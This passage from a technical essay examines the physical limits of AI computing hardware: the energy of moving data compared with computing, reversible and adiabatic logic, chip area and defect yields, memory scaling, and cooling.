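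The measured values are well above the 2023 estimates, mainly because they include more. The 0.15 pJ covers the logic of the operation, while a test program's measurement also includes the energy needed to bring the numbers to the multiplier. The 5 pJ for external memory is close to the 4.6 pJ that the A100's memory chips use. The other 8.5 pJ is used on the GPU, where the bit still has to travel a long way. Dally estimates that a round trip across a GPU is 48 mm and takes 4.8 pJ. At that rate, the 0.6 pJ for sending a bit "across a chip" would be enough to send it only 6 mm.

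The memory in these GPUs is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Olgun and colleagues measured the H200's memory drawing 248 watts while it delivered 4.52 × 10^12 bytes a second. That is 6.9 pJ per bit, not counting the energy needed to move the bit across the GPU, and twice the 3.44 pJ that Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) quote in *RPU* for the same type of memory. The measured figure is safer to use because it includes the power the memory draws just to stay ready. Olgun and colleagues' model predicts almost no improvement for HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, at 6.2 to 6.7 pJ per bit. Processors are still improving, though. Jarmusch (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, measured 32% better energy efficiency on NVIDIA's B200 than on the H200.

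According to IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2015), switching a memory cell and the amplifier that reads it takes little more energy than switching logic, and most of the energy goes into carrying the data out. Adiletta and colleagues cite a breakdown for HBM in which moving data inside the stack uses 74% of the energy, the connection to the processor uses 14%, and opening the row of cells uses 12%.

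In Horowitz's figures, fetching a 16-bit number from memory took the same energy as 300 to 600 multiplications. In the measured figures, it takes the energy of 300 operations on the A100 and 360 on the H100. Fetching and computing both use much less energy than in 2014, but the ratio between them has hardly changed, even though HBM brought the memory much closer to the processor.

### What a FLOP count leaves out

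An AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. To use a weight, the chip multiplies it by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two FLOP. Suppose that an operation costs 0.15 pJ and memory costs 5 pJ per bit. Fetching one 16-bit weight then costs

16 × 5 = 80 pJ, as much as 80 / 0.15 ≈ 530 operations.

The chip has to use the weight about 270 times before the arithmetic has consumed as much energy as the fetch, and several thousand times before the fetch energy is negligible. With the measured H100 values, the two are equal after about 180 uses.

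Chips get this reuse by processing requests in batches, so that all the requests in a batch share one reading of the weights. A language model with 10 billion weights, for example, needs about 20 billion FLOP to produce one token (a word or part of a word). The arithmetic uses 3 millijoules, and reading all the weights uses 800 millijoules. With a batch size of 1, each token therefore uses 803 millijoules. With a batch size of 270, each token's share of the reading falls to about 3 millijoules and its total to about 6. The FLOP count per token is the same in both cases, but the energy differs by a factor of more than 130.

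Measurements show the same thing. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the H100 at 700 watts and about 990 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 16 bits, which would be 0.7 pJ per operation. Adiletta and colleagues measured about 1 pJ when the chip had plenty of reuse, and 10 to 1,000 times more at small batch sizes. (How far this slows AI systems down, as well as costing energy, is a separate question.)

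The energy per FLOP varies even on one chip at one precision. The A100 uses 0.70 pJ per operation in its matrix units but 13 pJ in its general-purpose units. Much of the difference is overhead. Dally gives about 30 pJ, on an older manufacturing process, for fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its operands. This is 20 times the energy of a single 16-bit multiply-and-add, but only about a fifth of the total for an instruction that multiplies small matrices. The matrix units also work in blocks of fixed size and fill any empty places with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that with small batches the A100 does up to 64 times as many operations as the model needs, so a count of the operations the chip performed can also greatly overstate the computation the model requires.

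Lower precision saves energy but makes reuse more important. Going from 16 bits to 4 means moving a quarter as many bits. In principle, multiplication takes about one-sixteenth the energy, since a simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. On Rubin, the peak arithmetic rate rises about ninefold. Fetching therefore takes a larger share of the total energy, and a 4-bit weight must be used more times than a 16-bit one before the energy spent computing with it matches the energy spent fetching it.

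A chip's advertised FLOP/J thus applies to work that reuses data a lot. Anyone who multiplies it by a power budget to estimate how much thinking a machine could do is assuming that the thinking also reuses data a lot.

### How much could the remedies save?

A remedy can save energy only on the part of the data's journey that it changes. Of the 13.1 pJ the A100 uses to move each bit, about 8.5 pJ is used on the GPU. If the breakdown that Adiletta and colleagues cite holds for the A100, about 4 pJ is used inside the memory stack and only 0.6 pJ in the connection between the stack and the GPU.

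**Low-swing signalling** sends bits as small changes in voltage. A wire that swings by 0.1 volts but draws its charge from a 1-volt supply uses C × 1 × 0.1, a tenth of the usual energy. If it has its own 0.1-volt supply, it uses a hundredth. The receiver needs an amplifier to restore the signal, which takes energy and time, and designers often run two wires side by side so that noise on both cancels out. For these reasons the method suits long wires. If it saved 80% of the energy on the 48 mm round trip across the GPU, reading a bit would take about 9.3 pJ instead of 13.1.

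Using it only on the connection to memory would achieve much less. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) reports that Samsung lowered the voltage of that connection in HBM4 from 1.1 to 0.75 volts. This should cut the connection's switching energy by more than half. But when Olgun and colleagues modelled HBM4 with similar reductions and slightly lower voltages inside the stack, the energy per bit fell by only 3.7 to 9.5%. Running HBM4 at its full standard speed cancelled most of that saving.

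Optical links don't charge a long wire, so their energy use hardly depends on distance. However, their laser, modulator (which puts the data on the light) and receiver use a fixed amount of energy per bit. If a wire uses 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, an optical link that uses 1 pJ per bit in total would use as much energy as 10 mm of wire. One that uses 5 pJ would match 50 mm of wire, which is longer than any straight path across a GPU. Optics therefore makes most sense between chips. Karfakis and colleagues estimate that memory housed separately from the GPU uses 24 pJ per bit, of which the link and switch use 10.5 pJ. Replacing both with a 1 pJ optical link would reduce the total to 14.5 pJ, still slightly more than HBM uses now, because most of the remaining energy is used in the wires at either end.

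**Computing inside memory** shortens those wires by putting the arithmetic next to the cells. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million weights, which could all stay in place while 4,096 inputs come in and 4,096 results go out. In Adiletta and colleagues' model of HBM, opening a row takes 0.18 pJ per bit and moving the data takes 0.2 pJ per bit per millimetre. With the multipliers a millimetre from the cells, fetching a 16-bit weight would take about 6 pJ, the energy of 40 operations at 0.15 pJ each instead of 530.

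This could save the most energy of the three, but mostly for work that reuses data little. A conventional chip that uses each weight thousands of times already spreads the energy of fetching it over those uses. The processes that make dense memory also make bulky logic that uses a lot of power, and arithmetic circuits take up space that could have held data. HBM4 stacks can have a bottom layer made with a logic process, where arithmetic would fit more easily, but the bits would still have to travel through the stack to reach it. Some designs avoid digital multiplication by storing weights as electrical conductances and adding up the currents on a shared wire. Noise limits their precision, and they need converters to turn the results back into digital numbers.

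Another option is to keep the weights in fast memory on the processor chip itself. Companies already do this, but little fits there. Adiletta and colleagues note that a model with 70 billion weights takes four of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips, or hundreds of Groq's processors. They propose keeping HBM but removing most of its capacity, which shortens the wires inside. They calculate that a 768-megabyte stack would use 1.45 pJ per bit, compared with 3.44 for a standard stack of up to 48 gigabytes. Each gigabyte would cost 1.8 times as much, and nobody has built such a stack yet.

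## Can a computer avoid these energy costs by running reversibly?

In principle, a computer can avoid most of this energy use by running reversibly. A reversible computer loses no information, so the Landauer limit sets no minimum energy for its operations. It also moves charge gradually enough to recover most of the energy, which on present chips would save far more than avoiding the Landauer limit. Measured savings are still small: a silicon test chip in 2025 saved about 30% of the energy used by an adder. Larger savings require slower circuits and more of them.

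### A gate that loses nothing

The Fredkin gate, devised by Edward Fredkin of MIT, has three inputs and three outputs. The first input is the control, and its bit passes through unchanged. If the control is 0, the other two bits also pass through unchanged. If it is 1, they swap places. Running the outputs through the same gate again undoes any swap, so the inputs can always be recovered.

A Fredkin gate computes a AND b when a is on the control line, b is on the second line and a fixed 0 is on the third. If a is 1, the gate swaps the second and third lines, so the third output is b. If a is 0, it leaves them in place, and the third output is 0. With a fixed 0 on the second line and a fixed 1 on the third, the gate outputs a copy of a and its opposite. Fredkin gates can therefore do AND, NOT and copying, which is enough for any logical function.

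However, the AND now has two extra outputs, which Bennett and Landauer call garbage bits. A long computation produces many of them, and erasing them would use the energy that the reversible gates were meant to save.

### Computing forwards, then backwards

Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, found a way to clear the garbage in 1973:

1. Run the computation forwards and keep every garbage bit.
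2. Copy the answer into blank memory. This loses nothing, because the original is still there.
3. Run the computation backwards. Each gate undoes its own work, and the garbage turns back into the fixed 0s and 1s that the gates started with.

Only the input and the answer remain. The method roughly doubles the number of steps, which may be tolerable, but its memory use grows with the length of the computation. Bennett's 1989 version saves memory by keeping only a few checkpoints (copies of the machine's complete state) and recomputing the others as needed.

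*Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) describes the extra work that running reversibly requires. For a computation of 1,024 stages, a reversible machine with room for 1,024 checkpoints needs 2,047 moves, each of which computes or uncomputes one stage. With room for only 11 checkpoints, Bennett's method needs 3^10, or 59,049, moves. Each extra checkpoint doubles the length of computation the machine can handle but triples the number of moves. With 11 checkpoints, the machine makes about 58 moves per stage, so it saves energy only if a reversible move uses less than about 1/58 of the energy of an ordinary stage.

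According to *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017), if a computation normally takes time T and memory S, the 1989 method takes time proportional to T^(1+ε) and memory proportional to S log T. Here ε is a small positive number. A reversible machine can also use only memory proportional to S, but *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* notes that the time may then grow exponentially.

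Erasing something occasionally can take less energy than never erasing. Suppose a reversible move takes one unit of energy, erasing a checkpoint takes five, and there is room for eight checkpoints. Thumann and Soloveichik's best schedule for a long computation runs seven stages reversibly, cleans up, and then erases one old checkpoint. This takes 13 moves and one erasure, for a total of 18 units, or about 2.6 per stage. Erasing after every stage would take 6 units per stage. If an erasure takes no more energy than a move, the best policy is to erase everything, and extra memory saves no energy.

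### Charging a wire slowly

Reversible logic saves little energy if the circuit still discards the charge on its wires. An ordinary gate connects an uncharged wire to the full supply voltage. In adiabatic charging, the gate connects the wire while the supply is at zero volts, and the supply voltage then rises slowly enough that the wire's voltage stays just below it.

Moving a charge of CV in a time t takes a current of CV/t. A current I through a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, so over the whole time the loss is

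(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV².

This holds when t is much longer than RC, the wire's response time. The 1 mm wire from earlier has a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads and is charged to 1 volt. If the path to it has a resistance of 1,000 ohms, RC is 0.2 nanoseconds. Charging the wire suddenly wastes 100 fJ. Charging it over 2 nanoseconds wastes about 20 fJ, and over 20 nanoseconds about 2 fJ.

Long wires are harder to run reversibly because resistance and capacitance both grow with length. If most of the resistance is in the wire, a wire ten times the length takes a hundred times as long to charge with the same percentage loss. Ordinary repeaters would speed up charging, but they dissipate their energy.

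To get the energy back, the circuit has to lower the supply voltage while the supply is connected to the wire. The supply must start at the wire's present voltage, or charge will rush across the difference. So the circuit must use information from somewhere other than the wire to determine whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for these circuits, states that the charge has no path back to the supply unless the circuit uncomputes the bit. Reversible logic therefore matters for chips that are still tens of thousands of times above the Landauer limit, because it makes it possible to recover the wire's whole ½CV², which is far more than kT ln 2.

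### Trading speed for hardware

The energy lost per operation is inversely proportional to the time t that the operation takes, so running a circuit ten times slower cuts the loss per operation tenfold. The chip also does a tenth as many operations per second, so its power falls a hundredfold. Doing the same work in the same time then takes ten chips.

| Slowdown | Energy per operation | Power per chip | Chips for equal throughput | Total power |
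|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 10 | 1/10 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 | 100 | 1/100 |

Slowing the clock does not reduce the energy an ordinary CMOS chip wastes per switch, which stays at ½CV² unless the designer also lowers the voltage.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on what the chips cost. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2022) by Michael Frank, who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, add the cost of making the devices to the cost of powering them. Suppose an adiabatic chip costs 1 unit to make and 4 units to power over its life. Two chips at half speed cost 2 to make and 2 to power, so the total falls from 5 to 4. Four chips at quarter speed cost 4 to make and 1 to power, which brings the total back to 5. If the chip and its electricity cost the same at full speed, any slowdown raises the total.

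### The practical obstacles

Leakage limits how far slowing down can help. As t increases, the charging loss falls and the leakage loss rises, and their sum is lowest where the two are equal. That minimum is proportional to the square root of the leakage power. Cutting leakage a hundredfold therefore lowers the minimum energy per operation only tenfold, and reaching that minimum requires running ten times slower.

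The clock may be a harder problem. In an adiabatic chip the clock is also the power supply. Its voltage has to rise and fall up to billions of times a second, and it has to take back energy on each fall. The usual solution is a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between the chip's capacitance and a coil, but the coil's resistance wastes some of that energy on every cycle. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) calculates the effect for a 100-watt, one-square-centimetre chip running at 1 GHz. Copper coils built into the chip would limit the energy saving to a factor of 6 or 13, depending on their shape, even if nothing else wasted any energy.

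DeBenedictis proposes superconducting coils instead, which have no resistance but must be kept very cold. One or two layers of them would be enough for the control chips of some quantum computers, which already run at about 4 K. An AI chip such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

Reversible circuits also need more gates and wires to carry the garbage bits and uncompute them, and how many more depends on the task. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), Frank notes that a computer can simulate a reversible physical system with hardly any overhead, while other tasks have some. The basic step of AI programs, adding a product to a running total, is reversible for whole numbers because subtracting the product restores the old total. Rounding the result is not reversible, and the multiplier's intermediate results still need clearing.

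Correcting errors also erases bits, but very few if the parts are reliable. If one operation in a million fails at random, recording which ones failed takes only about 21 bits per million operations. Errors matter more in designs where small ones build up. Bennett and Landauer describe an imaginary computer made of frictionless colliding billiard balls. It could run fast without losing energy, but the thermal motion of the balls' molecules would spoil its results after a few dozen collisions.

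Finally, engineers lack design tools. Ordinary chip-design software minimises area or delay and allows gates to discard their inputs. *RENESIS* converts an ordinary circuit to a reversible one in any of eight adiabatic styles and compares the energy recovered with the overhead of uncomputing.

### What the test chips have shown

Research programmes have made about a dozen adiabatic CMOS test chips, by DeBenedictis's count. Many worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell.

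The best-known recent reversible chip is Ice River, from the London company Vaire Computing, where Frank is now a senior scientist. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip resonating power supply.

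Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises an EE Times report, says the chip uses a 22-nanometre process, several generations old, and handles data at 500 MHz. Its recovery factor was 1.77 for a simple bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, while simulations had predicted 2. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor as the energy that drives the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. A factor of 1.41 therefore means a saving of 29% (1 − 1/1.41), and 1.77 means 44%.

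A recovery factor above 1 shows that the resonator returns energy to the circuit, but not that the adder beats the best conventional adder, which would have fewer gates to drive and could run at a lower voltage. In *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told Clarke that the team had kept the logic simple and unoptimized, with only shift registers (which pass bits along a row) and adders. Competitive performance, power and area were aims for the second chip. A processor would also need memory, control circuits and a power-clock that reaches all of them. The articles that Vaire listed on its website in late 2026 include no results from a newer chip.

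Simulations suggest that newer transistors could do better. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) modelled a set of gates, a two-bit multiplier and a four-bit comparator. These circuits used as little as about a fifth of the energy of ordinary CMOS, but only at reduced frequencies and raised supply voltages. Ordinary CMOS can also save energy at lower speeds by running at a lower voltage, so the advantage over CMOS designed for the same speed is probably smaller.

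Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the physical limits. Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025), in *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, sent bits, each a tiny whirl of current, around a ring of 256 superconducting switches at 4.2 K. Moving a bit past one switch dissipated less than kT ln 2 of energy, as long as a trip around the ring took more than 0.7 nanoseconds. The ring doesn't compute anything. It only moves bits, so the result doesn't break the Landauer limit. When the team added devices designed for reversible logic to a second ring, the loss rose to about 16 times the limit, which they attribute to unintended energy barriers where these devices met the rest of the ring.

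A superconducting processor already exists. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (2025) cites MANA, a 2020 microprocessor whose adiabatic switches use 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per operation. The switches run at 4.2 K, and cooling them with even an ideal refrigerator would raise the total to about 10^-19 joules. Real refrigerators need several times more. Even then, the total is far below the 10^-16 joules a present transistor uses, but it covers only the switches.

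### Can it work at a useful speed?

In the 2020 conversation, Frank said that nobody knew of a fundamental limit on how far engineers could improve the trade-off between energy loss and speed, though there might be one. The formula for adiabatic charging describes today's transistors and wires, and a switch with lower resistance or capacitance would lose less energy at the same speed. *Introduction to Reversible Computing* lists developing such switches among the field's main research problems.

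Frank also argues that existing transistors could do far better than the test chips. An article of his, excerpted in Slashdot's *Can We Surpass Moore's Law With Reversible Computing?*, describes 2004 simulations in which a reversible circuit lost as little as 1.6 × 10^-19 joules per transistor per cycle. That is about 55 times the Landauer limit and a hundred-thousandth of the signal energy in chips of that time. In an online comment as mikepfrank, he defended an estimate, based on analysis and circuit simulations, that savings could reach 4,000-fold. He attributes the lack of practical machines to low funding, and put spending on reversible computing at tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing.

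Sceptics mostly accept the physics but doubt the engineering. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that adiabatic computing is slow, and that adding chips to make up for it raises the cost. DeBenedictis describes a repeating cycle in which a project builds a working test chip, meets the same objections about leakage, area and speed, and ends, and then a new project starts with the same idea. Quanta Magazine (2025) also reports that Earley's own theoretical analysis in 2022 found that a reversible computer must still give off some heat, though much less than a conventional one.

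The two sides largely agree on the obstacles. Frank concedes in his comment that the quality of the resonator limits the 4,000-fold saving in practice, and DeBenedictis calculates that with copper coils on a 1 GHz chip, the saving is at most about 13-fold. Spending more on logic circuits wouldn't raise that limit. A better resonator or a much slower clock might, but the slower clock would need the extra hardware that Shrivastava warns about. Frank expected the transition to take perhaps decades, even after researchers had solved the fundamental problems.

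## How much circuitry fits on a chip, and how is it kept cool?

Running circuits more slowly saves energy, but doing the same amount of computation in the same time then takes more circuits, and so more silicon. The largest ordinary chips are a little over 800 mm², because chip-making machines can't print a much larger area at once and because larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. Manufacturers can get around both limits by joining chips together, but they then have to supply power to the combined circuitry and remove its heat.

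### The printable area

Chip makers print many chips on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. A lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask onto one part of the wafer, shrinking it fourfold in each dimension, then repeats the exposure on the next part. The mask's pattern measures up to 104 by 132 mm, so each exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². A chip normally has to fit within a single exposure.

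The newest machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) and have a smaller field. Their optics have a higher numerical aperture (NA), so they gather light from a wider cone and print finer detail, down to 8 nm instead of 13. With the wider cone, light would strike the mask at too steep an angle if the machine still shrank the image fourfold in both directions. High-NA optics therefore shrink the image eightfold in one direction, which halves the field, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE*. The same mask now covers only 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm².

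NVIDIA's H100, at 814 mm², would need two exposures stitched together on a High-NA EUV machine. According to SemiAnalysis, these machines align layers to within 0.6 nm, which Intel and ASML consider good enough for stitching without a penalty. Chip designers may still object, since they would probably have to follow special rules near the seam. Braun reports in *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV* that ASML is working with Intel, Samsung and TSMC on larger masks, which would again allow chips of about 800 mm² without stitching. They plan a pilot in 2031 and volume production from 2033.

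### Defects and how to live with them

A speck of dust or a flaw in one layer can ruin a circuit. If defects fall at random with an average density D, the chance that a chip of area A has none is exp(−D × A). Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) cites a density of about 0.1 per square centimetre for TSMC's 5 nm process. An 814 mm² die (a single piece of silicon) then has 0.1 × 8.14 = 0.814 defects on average, and the share of perfect dies is

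exp(−0.814) = 0.44, or 44%.

A 100 mm² die would be free of defects 90% of the time. Real defects tend to cluster, so somewhat more dies are free of them than the formula predicts.

Makers don't need perfect dies if they include spare parts. The H100 has 144 identical processing units, but NVIDIA sells it with 132 switched on, so up to 12 can be faulty. If these units filled half the die and nothing in the other half had a spare, only defects in the unprotected half would ruin the chip, and 67% of dies would be usable. In practice designers build spares into the memory and wiring too. Dies average only 0.8 defects each, far too few to need 12 spare units, so NVIDIA probably also switches off units that work but are slow or leak too much current.

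Another method is to build a processor from chiplets, which are separate dies joined in one package. Four dies of 204 mm² have the same total area as an H100, but 82% of dies that size would be perfect, and the maker can test each one before joining them. Chiplets also allow a processor to be larger than the printable field. NVIDIA's Rubin joins two dies of around 800 mm² each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026), and Lockwood lists four such dies for Rubin Ultra, planned for the second half of 2027. However, moving a bit between dies usually takes more energy than moving it within one.

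Cerebras makes a single square chip from each wafer, using about two-thirds of the wafer's area. Its WSE-3 chip measures 46,225 mm² and is made with more than one exposure. blackyabhishek's *Cerebras WSE-3* models it as 84 regions of 17 by 30 mm. The chip would have about 46 defects, so the chance of a perfect one is about 1 in 10^20. Of its 970,000 tiny cores, 900,000 are active, and its wiring can route signals around the faulty ones.

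Cerebras calculates that a wafer of H100-sized dies would lose 164 times as much area to defects as a WSE-3, because a defect disables about 6 mm² on the GPU and 0.05 mm² on the WSE-3. But the GPU wafer would lose only 361 mm² of its 58,608 mm², or 0.6%. Nvidia and Cerebras both switch off far more than that, about 8% of the H100's units and 7% of the WSE-3's cores. The small cores matter because they make a wafer-sized chip possible, but they save little silicon compared with a GPU that has spare units.

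### How close together are the transistors?

The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm², so each takes up about 10,000 nm² on average, equal to a square 100 nm on a side. Its manufacturing process belongs to the "5 nm" generation, but such names, which once referred to a length on the chip, are now only labels for successive generations. The transistor counts and die sizes in the table come from Wccftech, except for Rubin's approximate size, which comes from HWCooling.

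| NVIDIA chip | Process name | Transistors (billions) | Area (mm²) | Millions per mm² | Average spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GK110 | 28 nm | 7.1 | 551 | 13 | 279 nm |
| V100 | 12 nm | 21.1 | 815 | 26 | 197 nm |
| A100 | 7 nm | 54.2 | 826 | 66 | 123 nm |
| H100 | 5 nm | 80 | 814 | 98 | 101 nm |
| Rubin | 3 nm | 336 | about 1,600 | 210 | 69 nm |

From the first row to the last, the number in the process name fell by a factor of nine and the average spacing by a factor of four. Density rose 16-fold, whereas taking the names literally would imply about an 87-fold rise.

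Chip density now grows more slowly than in the heyday of Moore's law, when each generation doubled it. TSMC says its 2 nm process has a little over 1.15 times the chip density of its 3 nm process. Its next full generation, A14, is due to pack logic over 20% more densely than the 2 nm process, according to TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*. Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV* reports that ASML expects the A7 generation to reach volume production around 2033, and that still finer printing will need new optics in the second half of the 2030s.

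Markov notes that the spacing of atoms limits even radically different devices to about one per nanometre, or 10^12 per mm² in a single layer. That is nearly 5,000 times Rubin's density. Ordinary transistors become hard to shrink well before that limit, because some of their insulating layers are only a few atoms thick and a few missing atoms change how they behave.

### Memory cells have almost stopped shrinking

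SRAM, the fast memory on processor chips, normally uses six transistors per bit. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reports that TSMC's high-density SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres in both its 5 nm and enhanced 3 nm processes. Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* reports that, apart from SRAM, density improved 1.6 to 1.7 times between these processes.

Take a chip whose area is half logic and half SRAM. If the logic shrinks by a factor of 1.65 and the SRAM not at all, the chip shrinks to

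0.5/1.65 + 0.5 = 0.80 of its former area.

The designer gets a density gain of 1.25 instead of 1.65. SRAM now fills 62% of the chip, so the next such step would help even less.

At 2 nm, TSMC's SRAM reached 38.1 million bits per mm², 1.1 times the density of the previous generation. Lapedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that TSMC achieved this by trimming the circuits around the memory cells, which stayed at 0.021 µm². Cells of that size with nothing between them would hold about 48 million bits per mm², so further trimming can increase the density by at most about a quarter.

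SRAM density matters for AI because large models have so many weights. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights needs 4 × 10^12 bits. At TSMC's best density, that takes 105,000 mm² of SRAM, or about 130 dies the size of an H100 holding nothing but memory. The same weights fit in the HBM of two Rubin packages, because HBM stacks several layers of DRAM, which uses one transistor per bit where SRAM uses six. Keeping weights in on-chip memory would save the energy needed to fetch them from farther away, but a large model would need a great deal of silicon, and newer processes are doing little to reduce that amount.

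### Arithmetic, memory, wiring and the edge

Arithmetic takes up a small part of an AI chip. Ho and colleagues divided the H100's transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it does per clock tick and got about 148,000 transistors per operation. They estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800, or 3% of that. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, it still uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as the bare multiplier needs. The extra transistors are used for control circuits, for storing and moving the numbers, and for making the circuit fast and reliable. Cerebras estimates that caches, memory controllers and on-chip communication take up perhaps as much as half the area of a die.

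Most of the wiring lies above the transistors. Markov describes stacks of up to 16 layers, with thin, dense wires for short connections and wires spaced up to 32 times as far apart for long ones. Designers also leave some regions of the silicon underneath free of transistors to make room for routing and the power supply.

Connections to the outside are harder to add. If they run along the edge, doubling the length of a chip's sides gives it four times the circuitry but only twice the edge. The WSE-3 has 57 times the area of an H100 but only about 7.5 times the perimeter. Shrinking the transistors on a chip of fixed size also increases the number of transistors per millimetre of edge. The H100 has 3.8 times as many transistors as the V100, with the same length of edge.

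Faster signalling makes up for some of this. Connections through the face of the chip help more, because their number can grow with the area. But a thick stack of circuits meets the same problem again, since its contents grow with its volume and its outside connections only with its surface. (Distance across a chip also delays signals, which is a separate limit.)

### Getting the heat out

For decades, packing transistors more tightly did not make chips hotter, because the voltage fell as the transistors shrank. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes this pattern, known as Dennard scaling. Each generation's gates took half the area and drew half the power while running 1.4 times as fast, so the power per square millimetre didn't change.

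The rule failed once voltages stopped falling. If only the dimensions shrink, the energy per switch falls by a factor of about 1.4 while twice as many gates fit in the same area. Power density then rises by about 1.4 times per generation at a constant clock rate, or doubles if the clock speeds up as before.

Heat flux, the heat that must leave through each square centimetre, is power divided by silicon area. The H100's power limit is 700 watts. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gives a maximum of 23,000 watts for the whole system built around Cerebras's previous wafer-sized chip. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs allows 2,500 watts for each GPU.

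| Chip | Power (W) | Silicon area (cm²) | Heat flux (W/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 8.1 | at most 86 |
| Cerebras WSE-2 | 23,000 | 462 | at most 50 |
| Rubin | 2,500 | about 16 | at most 156 |

These are upper bounds on the average, because the power figures also include memory for the H100 and a share of the site's networking and cooling for Rubin. Busy spots on a chip can run well above the average.

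In 2011 the National Research Council called 130 watts the physical limit for cooling a processor with air. NVIDIA has since sold air-cooled servers full of 700-watt H100s, with bigger heat sinks and stronger fans, so 130 watts was a limit of the equipment and chip sizes of the time. Liquids carry away far more heat than air. In *High-Performance Heat Sinking for VLSI* (1981), Tuckerman and Pease cut microscopic channels into the back of a piece of silicon and pumped water through them, which removed 790 W/cm² while the silicon became 71 °C hotter than the incoming water.

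The temperature rise is roughly proportional to the heat flux, so the same channels would keep a chip at 156 W/cm² within about 14 °C of the water. Commercial coolers do worse, because the heat first has to cross the joint between the chip and a metal plate, but there is still room to spare. Wccftech's *Nvidia Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reports that Rubin's trays use water at 45 °C, which outdoor air can usually cool again without refrigeration.

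Stacking would use up this margin quickly. A stack's power grows with the number of layers, but the heat still leaves through the top and bottom. Ten layers that each produced as much heat as an H100 would give off 860 W/cm² through one face, more than Tuckerman and Pease removed. Coolant could flow between the layers, but the channels would take up space needed for the vertical wires that make stacking worthwhile.

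The number of layers that can be stacked depends on how much power each one uses. Memory stacks well because most of its cells are idle at any moment. Logic could be stacked too if each operation used less energy. Ten layers that each used a tenth of the power would be no harder to cool than one. Markov judged in 2014 that stacks of two or three layers were useful mainly for improving yield, speeding up connections and combining different kinds of chip.

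### What became of dark silicon?

If a chip has more transistors than its power budget can run, some must stay off, and these are called dark silicon. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) combined the industry roadmap with data on real processors, and assumed a fixed budget of 125 watts for 111 mm² of processor cores. It predicted that 21% of that area would be dark at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm.

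In one example, an Intel core at 45 nm took up 22.3 mm² and used 15.6 watts. Five of them nearly filled the chip's area but used only 78 watts, so area limited the number of cores. By the roadmap's projections, the same core at 8 nm would take up 0.71 mm² and use 1.88 watts. The chip would have room for 156 cores but only enough power for about 67, leaving 57% of its area dark.

They also predicted that by 2024 processors would be 7.9 times as fast on parallel programs as in 2008, whereas doubling their speed with every generation would have made them 32 times as fast. Markov's review repeated others' more pessimistic warning that 99% of the chip would soon be dark.

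Power did limit chips, but designers still made use of the area, partly by keeping clocks slow. The roadmap projected that the Intel core would run at 11.8 GHz by 8 nm, while the H100 runs at about 1.8 GHz, and slower circuits need less power. The power budget also rose, from 125 watts to 700 and more, although on much larger chips. The H100's heat flux is below the 113 W/cm² that the forecast allowed for its cores.

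The biggest change was specialisation. A circuit built for one task uses far less energy than a general-purpose core, and it can stay off when it isn't needed. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) says this trades chip area for power efficiency but increases emissions from manufacturing. GPUs make the same trade when they include separate units for different precisions. The 2011 model left out specialised units, but its lead author, Esmaeilzadeh, told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* that specialisation and approximate arithmetic had a lot of potential. He was already designing "neural processing units".

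The model also predicted that some of the chip would stay dark for reasons unrelated to heat. It stopped adding cores once doubling their number raised performance by less than 10%, and many of its test programs couldn't keep dozens of cores busy. The matrix arithmetic in AI models is much easier to split up, so AI chips can use far more processing units at once.

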